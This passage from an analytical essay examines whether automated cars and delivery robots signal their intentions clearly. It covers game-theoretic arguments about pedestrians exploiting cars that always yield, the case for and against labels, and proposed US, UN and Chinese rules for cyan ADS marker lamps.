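A single overall score would hide a value judgment about how much each measure should count. Suppose two robots complete every delivery. The first scores 1.0 for time, but people guess its passing side correctly only 55% of the time, so it scores 0.55 for legibility. The second scores 0.95 for time and 0.90 for legibility. The second robot has the higher weighted average only if legibility counts for more than 12.5% of the total. A buyer who sees only the total can't tell which robot she would have preferred had she seen the separate scores.

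The same is true of the social navigation formula described at the start. Mavrogiannis and colleagues deliberately leave its social cost undefined and note that it could represent anything from social compliance to adversarial behaviour. A company can therefore say that its robot minimises a social cost even if that cost gives no weight to whether people understand the robot.

### When people know a machine will yield

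The most serious objection to understandable machines is that people will take advantage of them. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to analyse how pedestrians and automated cars would interact at crosswalks. He compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which each side does best by going while the other gives way, and both do terribly if neither gives way.

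Suppose that waiting for a car costs a pedestrian 1 and being hit costs her 1,000. These numbers are only for illustration:

| Her choice | Her cost if the car would stop | Her cost if it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Step out | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 |

If the chance that the car fails to stop is $p$, stepping out has an expected cost of $1{,}000p$ and waiting costs 1. She should step out when

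$$1{,}000\,p < 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

If a pedestrian counts being hit as a loss of 1,000 and human drivers fail to stop one time in 100, stepping out has an expected loss of 10, so she waits. If an automated car fails to stop one time in 10,000, the expected loss is only 0.1, so she crosses, and she doesn't have to be reckless to do so. In a magazine editorial, *Dear Reader*, Millard-Ball says that pedestrians are much better at the game of chicken than computers are, and points out that a human driver might be crazy or drunk, a possibility that keeps people on the kerb.

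Millard-Ball's model suggests that pedestrians will be able to "act with impunity", as his university, UC Santa Cruz, summarises it, and that this will slow automated cars down in cities and may hold back their adoption. In a blog post, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. Such gridlock is plausible on a busy street. If someone steps out every 12 seconds and holds a car up for 10, the car can move for only 2 seconds each time.

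But this objection to legible motion is weaker than it first appears. The pedestrian takes advantage of the fact that the car will brake if she steps out, whereas legible motion shows what it will do if she doesn't. Even when a car's motion makes it clear that it is going to drive on, she can make it stop by stepping in front of it. Making the motion less legible wouldn't prevent this, because she would still know that the car brakes for people.

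The car could win the game only by making her doubt that it would stop. With these numbers, for her doubt to be justified, the car would have to hit at least one in every 1,000 people who stepped out in front of it, and no company could defend that. A fine would be a better deterrent. If a fine were as bad for her as 50 waits and she got one every 25th time she stepped out, it would add the equivalent of two waits to stepping out, on average, and she would wait instead.

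Stopping distance also limits how safely a pedestrian can step in front of a car. A car doing 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², plus whatever distance it covers before the brakes take hold. It will hit someone who steps out 10 m ahead, however cautious its software is. She also can't easily confirm from experience that the chance of failure is below one in 1,000, just as she couldn't with a display.

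It's also debatable whether pedestrians who step out are exploiting anything. They already have priority at a zebra crossing, so a car that always yields just lets them use it. Millard-Ball himself thinks automated cars could help create neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians. Passengers would lose some time and pedestrians would gain some. Whether this is a problem depends on where it happens and whose time the city wants to protect.

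A delivery robot is even easier to take advantage of. If the harm to a pedestrian from being hit by one is 10 instead of 1,000, she can step out whenever the chance that it fails to stop is below one in 10. The boys who blocked robots in Pittsburgh did not need a display to know that the robots would stop.

### Do labels invite different treatment?

The exploitation objection is stronger against labels, because labels let pedestrians identify automated cars. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that people can take advantage of automated cars only if they can recognise them. While automated and human-driven cars share the streets and nobody can tell them apart, people may wait to make sure that a car has seen them.

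With the same failure rates as before, a pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart should wait for all of them until about 91% are automated, when the average chance of failure falls below one in 1,000. If the automated cars are labelled, she can step out in front of even the first one. When half the cars are automated, labels cut her average loss per encounter from 1 to 0.55, but they delay the passengers in the labelled cars. This could explain why developers and the public disagree about labels. The survey doesn't show that it does, but clear majorities of the experts expected other road users to cause problems for self-driving vehicles that drive cautiously.

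A label might also shift blame. HERE lists the concern that it could suggest other drivers, not the manufacturer, are responsible for dealing with the driverless car. A company could argue after a crash that the label had warned everyone to keep their distance.

On the other hand, a label is partly meant to make people treat the car differently. British learner drivers display a red L so that others will make allowances for them. If automated cars sometimes brake when a human wouldn't, a driver who knows she is behind one can leave a bigger gap. This works only if the cars behave alike. If one company's cars creep forward at junctions and another's wait, knowing that a car is automated doesn't help her much in predicting what it will do.

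It may no longer be possible to keep robotaxis anonymous, because the sensors on their roofs and the company names on their doors in effect label them already. Whether to label privately owned cars that drive themselves only some of the time is still an open question, since they look the same whether or not a human is driving.

There is little evidence of how people actually behave. Some people in the hidden-driver studies tested or harassed the car, and those who had heard about automated vehicles from the researchers tended to change their behaviour more, so labels would probably have some effect. But in the study where people started crossing sooner in front of the automated car, few recognised it as automated, so deliberate exploitation can't explain most of the difference. The studies also mostly covered first encounters, and over months people would learn what they could get away with.

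A company with a large fleet could test this by labelling half its cars at random, then recording how often people stepped out in front of each car or cut in, and how much room drivers behind left. Putting the same label on some human-driven cars would show how much of the difference came from the label and how much from the way automated cars drive.

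## Regulation: marker lamps and other duties to signal

On 23 October 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed rules to standardise ADS marker lamps, which show only that an automated driving system is in control. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026), NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit from the lamps and considers the evidence too limited to require them on every automated vehicle.

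These rules show what an authority considers settled. NHTSA seems fairly sure what a marker lamp should look like, but not sure whether cars need one.

### The US proposal

The lamps would come under Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108, which covers vehicle lighting. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) explains that this would be an "if equipped" standard, meaning that manufacturers would not have to fit the lamps, but any they did fit would have to meet the rules on colour, position, brightness and visibility.

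A car with the lamps would have four to eight of them, one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side, all at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground. According to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, a single front or rear lamp would sit on the car's centreline, while a pair would need matching heights and even spacing. Manufacturers couldn't add more cyan lights along the body. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* adds that the lamps could be no brighter than the parking lights.

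All the lamps would shine steadily and switch on and off together. They could be on only while the automated system is driving and nobody in the car has to watch the road, so they would stay off in a car using adaptive cruise control.

NHTSA chose cyan because other vehicle lights already use red, amber, white and flashing blue, according to UA.News' *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for autonomous vehicles*, which relays a report by The Verge. The specification largely follows SAE J3134, a voluntary standard from the engineering body SAE International.

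NHTSA argues that a uniform lamp would avoid confusing the public and help police and first responders deal with automated vehicles. It also cites an international survey in which more than 80% of drivers wanted a marker lamp to identify automated vehicles. That result is close to the British and American results in the previous section, and is equally weak evidence that the lamps would help. Drivers may also want the lamp for different reasons than pedestrians do.

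Making the lamps optional limits what people can learn from them. Suppose 20 cars in every 100 are driving themselves and half of those have marker lamps. A lit lamp reliably identifies an automated car, but 10 of the 90 cars without lamps are also driving themselves. Someone used to the lamps may assume that all 90 are driven by humans. If the lamps were mandatory, a car without a lit lamp would almost always be driven by a human.

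The proposal would also stop requiring manual controls for turn signals, hazard lights and headlight beams in vehicles without manual driving controls. These requirements cover switches inside the vehicle, so dropping them would not change what pedestrians see.

### The comments

Comments were due by 25 November 2026, 30 days after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reported that docket NHTSA-2026-1519 had about 30 comments by 2 November. Several were about glare from LED headlights, which has little to do with marker lamps.

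One commenter, Maxim Vovenko, asked NHTSA to consider how drivers would behave once they could recognise a driverless vehicle. He expected some to cut in or brake sharply in front of it, relying on the automated system to prevent a crash. This is the exploitation argument from the previous section, applied to drivers instead of pedestrians.

An optional standard partly answers Vovenko, because a company that fears such behaviour can leave the lamps off. But that choice also affects people outside the company. Some companies may leave the lamps off even where using them would do more good than harm overall, because their passengers lose time if other drivers exploit the lamps and the company gains little if the lamps help a police officer or a cyclist.

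Mercedes-Benz supports the lamps, provided that the public first learns what they mean, according to SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*. This condition is significant because most people have never seen a cyan lamp on a car, and pedestrians won't learn its meaning from a rule for manufacturers.

### The Mercedes-Benz lamps

Mercedes-Benz had already used such lamps with Drive Pilot, a system that could drive by itself in certain conditions if the person behind the wheel was ready to take over. The company obtained state approval for turquoise lights in 2023 and, as Potter reports, tested them in California and Nevada until 2025.

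Jalopnik explains that the company wanted other drivers and the police to know that the person behind the wheel was allowed to be distracted. The lamps therefore benefited its customers, since the police might otherwise stop a car whose driver was looking away from the road. A robotaxi company has less reason to fit them, because anyone close enough can see that the driver's seat is empty.

Mercedes-Benz later gave up this approach in favour of what UA.News calls a "Level 2++" system. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road constantly. Under NHTSA's proposal, a car using such a system couldn't switch on marker lamps. Mercedes-Benz, which pioneered the lamps in the United States, might therefore have little immediate use for them.

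Two states let one manufacturer use lamps of an unfamiliar colour, but the approvals are not evidence that pedestrians noticed the lamps or knew what they meant.

### Drafts at the United Nations and in China

Work on a UN standard began with stricter requirements. GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting experts, has been preparing drafts for the forum at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) that writes UN vehicle regulations. The technical specifications in GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), dated 1 June, would have made front and rear lamps mandatory on cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, and side lamps mandatory on some of these vehicles, depending on length. The lamps would come on automatically, and drivers could not switch them by hand.

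By 19 June, these specifications had become a draft UN Regulation, UNECE's *ADS Marker Lamps* (2026), which covered the approval of the lamps and their installation on vehicles. A revised draft of 7 September, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), applies only to vehicles that have the lamps. It also contains a tentative statement that nothing in the Regulation would stop a country from banning them, so a car's lamps could be legal in one country and illegal in a neighbouring one.

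UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a separate proposal of the same date, gives three reasons for the lamps: social acceptance, traffic management and enforcement, and letting emergency vehicles through smoothly. It would allow marker lamps to share a position with the turn signals, provided the marker lamp goes off on the side where the turn signal is flashing. Showing where the car will go therefore takes priority over showing that an automated system is driving.

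| Feature | US proposal | UN drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Optional | Mandatory in early June, only "if fitted" by September |
| Colour | Cyan | Blue-green |
| Lowest position | 38 cm | 25 cm in the June specifications |
| Side lamps | One or two on each side | Optional in the separate September proposal |
| Brightness | No more than the parking lights | Different levels for day and night |
| Combined with turn signals | No, visually separate from other lights | Allowed in the separate September proposal |

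A combined lamp that met the UN proposal would fail the American one, which also requires all the lamps to switch together. Manufacturers could probably satisfy both by fitting separate lamps at 38 cm or higher, but brightness may be harder to reconcile. GTB's June specifications require a front lamp to give at least 50 candela by day and 10 by night (a candle gives about one), and a rear lamp at least 20 by day and 4 by night. GTB evidently thought a lamp adequate at night could be too dim in daylight. The American cap on brightness might therefore make the lamp hard for pedestrians to see at noon.

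The September draft leaves several matters open, including which vehicles the rule should cover, what counts as day or night, and whether to allow lamps on the roof. A roof lamp would be easier to see over parked cars than one at knee height. Once finished, the UN Regulation will bind only the countries that apply it, and neither the United States nor China belongs to the agreement behind UN Regulations of this type.

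China has its own draft standard for turquoise lamps, which would take effect in 2028 if adopted, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha (*Mỹ, Trung Quốc xem xét chuẩn hóa đèn tín hiệu*). Regulators in three places have now chosen nearly the same colour, though only in drafts, so blue-green is likely to come to mean automation.

### What a pedestrian can't learn from the lamp

A marker lamp looks the same when a car is braking for a pedestrian, braking for a bend beyond her or about to drive past her. It doesn't show that the sensors have detected her or that the car will yield. Soha reports warnings from within the industry that people might assume both, and so feel safer than they should.

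A marker lamp on the car would have shown the family who had to jump back onto the pavement, from the start, that it was driving itself. That might have made them more cautious, but the lamp would not have warned them that the car was about to move off, because its light would have stayed the same.

A pedestrian who knows how automated cars usually behave can still use the lamp to help guess what a car will do. Suppose that at one crossing, automated cars yield to 95% of waiting pedestrians and human drivers to 60%, and one car in 10 is automated. Without lamps, she can expect an approaching car to yield 63.5% of the time. If she sees a lit lamp, she can raise her estimate to 95%.

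But she can't tell from the lamp whether this car is among the other 5%. A one-in-20 risk is far too high for stepping into the road, so she still has to watch whether the car slows down.

### Why status lamps came first

The reasons reported from NHTSA and UNECE mostly concern recognising that a vehicle is automated, and none is that pedestrians need to know whether a car will yield. Recognition may be enough for a police officer or a firefighter. An officer approaching a stationary car wants to know whether its software could make it drive off, and a lit marker lamp is at least a warning that it could.

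The other likely reasons are inferences. The car's software tracks whether it is driving, so a status lamp should rarely be wrong. The lamp also means the same thing to everyone who sees it. A yielding display depends on a plan that may change within a second, and it can mislead people in the ways described earlier.

A status lamp is also easier to regulate than a display that signals yielding. A laboratory can measure the lamp's colour and brightness without involving pedestrians. To approve a yielding display, a regulator would have to decide how often it may be wrong and which tests with people to accept.

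American politics probably matters too. NHTSA presents the changes to the lighting standard as part of a wider revision of rules written for human drivers, and its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said that removing such requirements would "reduce costs and enhance safety". An optional lamp fits easily into that programme, but a mandatory yielding display would not.

The lamp rules could also restrict future displays that signal yielding. The American proposal would prohibit a pulsing cyan light band like those tested in virtual reality, because marker lamps have to be steady and the car can't have any other cyan lights. The UNECE proposal also rules out flashing and any change in brightness except dimming at night. A company that wanted a light to signal yielding would have to choose another colour.

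It may be best for regulators to reserve cyan for showing that a vehicle is automated. If the colour sometimes also meant "yielding", a pedestrian could easily mistake "automated" for "yielding". But at a crossing, it is more useful for her to know that a vehicle is yielding than that it is automated.

### Duties that concern behaviour

A pedestrian at a crossing would benefit more from rules about how the car drives. Most such rules specific to automated vehicles are voluntary or are still drafts or plans.

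| Text | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic law on turn signals and crossings | In force | Binding |
| ISO/TR 23049, on external signals | Published in 2018 | Guidance only |
| UN global regulation on automated driving | Draft in January 2026 | Depends on national law |
| AV STEP, a US oversight programme | Proposed | Voluntary even if adopted |
| US tests of how automated vehicles behave | Planned | None yet |

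Traffic law typically requires a vehicle to yield to someone on a marked crossing, but it sets few requirements for how clearly the vehicle must show that it will yield. A car that brakes late but stops in time obeys the rule as fully as one that brakes early.

ISO/TR 23049, from the International Organization for Standardization, advises against telling pedestrians to walk. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so a company that put WALK on a windscreen would not be breaking a standard.

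The UN is also working on a global regulation for automated driving as a whole. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on a draft to help form the US position, including on how the text might relate to future US rules. A global technical regulation takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, or AV STEP, would set up a national programme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. Participation would be voluntary, so the companies whose cars confuse people the most could stay out.

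The regulatory agenda published by the US Office of Management and Budget lists a future rulemaking in which NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies" that automated systems must demonstrate in objective, practicable and repeatable tests. This plan could come closest to a duty to be legible, but whether the competencies would include making a stop easy to recognise is an open question.

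NHTSA could require a car that is yielding from 50 km/h to stop at least 4 m short of the pedestrian's path and, when it has room, to brake no harder than 2 m/s². At that limit the car would need 48 m to stop, so it would have to begin braking about 52 m from that path. A test track could check this with a dummy and a speed recorder. Researchers would first have to show that people recognise such a stop sooner, and the rule would need an exception for emergencies, when a car should brake as hard as it can.

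Regulators have also dealt with a case in which a vehicle can't signal through its motion because it has stopped. Land Line reports that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking in the United States, now allows driverless trucks to use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on a highway shoulder. Nobody is on board to put out warning triangles. Approaching drivers need to know only that the truck is there and isn't moving, so the beacon doesn't have to indicate any future movement.

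### Pavement robots

Marker lamps would do little for people who meet delivery robots. The UN drafts cover road vehicles and trailers, and a pedestrian can already see that a knee-high robot has no driver inside.

Axios reported in 2021 that delivery robots were gaining the legal rights of pedestrians in parts of the United States. This status can give a robot a right to be on the pavement, but it doesn't require the robot to show which side it will pass on, because pedestrians have no such duty. People usually manage without one because they can catch each other's eye, apologise and step back.

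Rules about stopping would be easier to write than rules about legible motion. A city could require robots to leave at least 90 cm clear for wheelchairs when they stop, to stay off kerb ramps except while crossing, and to be moved within a few minutes if they get stuck. An inspector could check the clearance with a tape measure. These rules would let wheelchair users get past a stopped robot even though they would still not know what it was going to do next.
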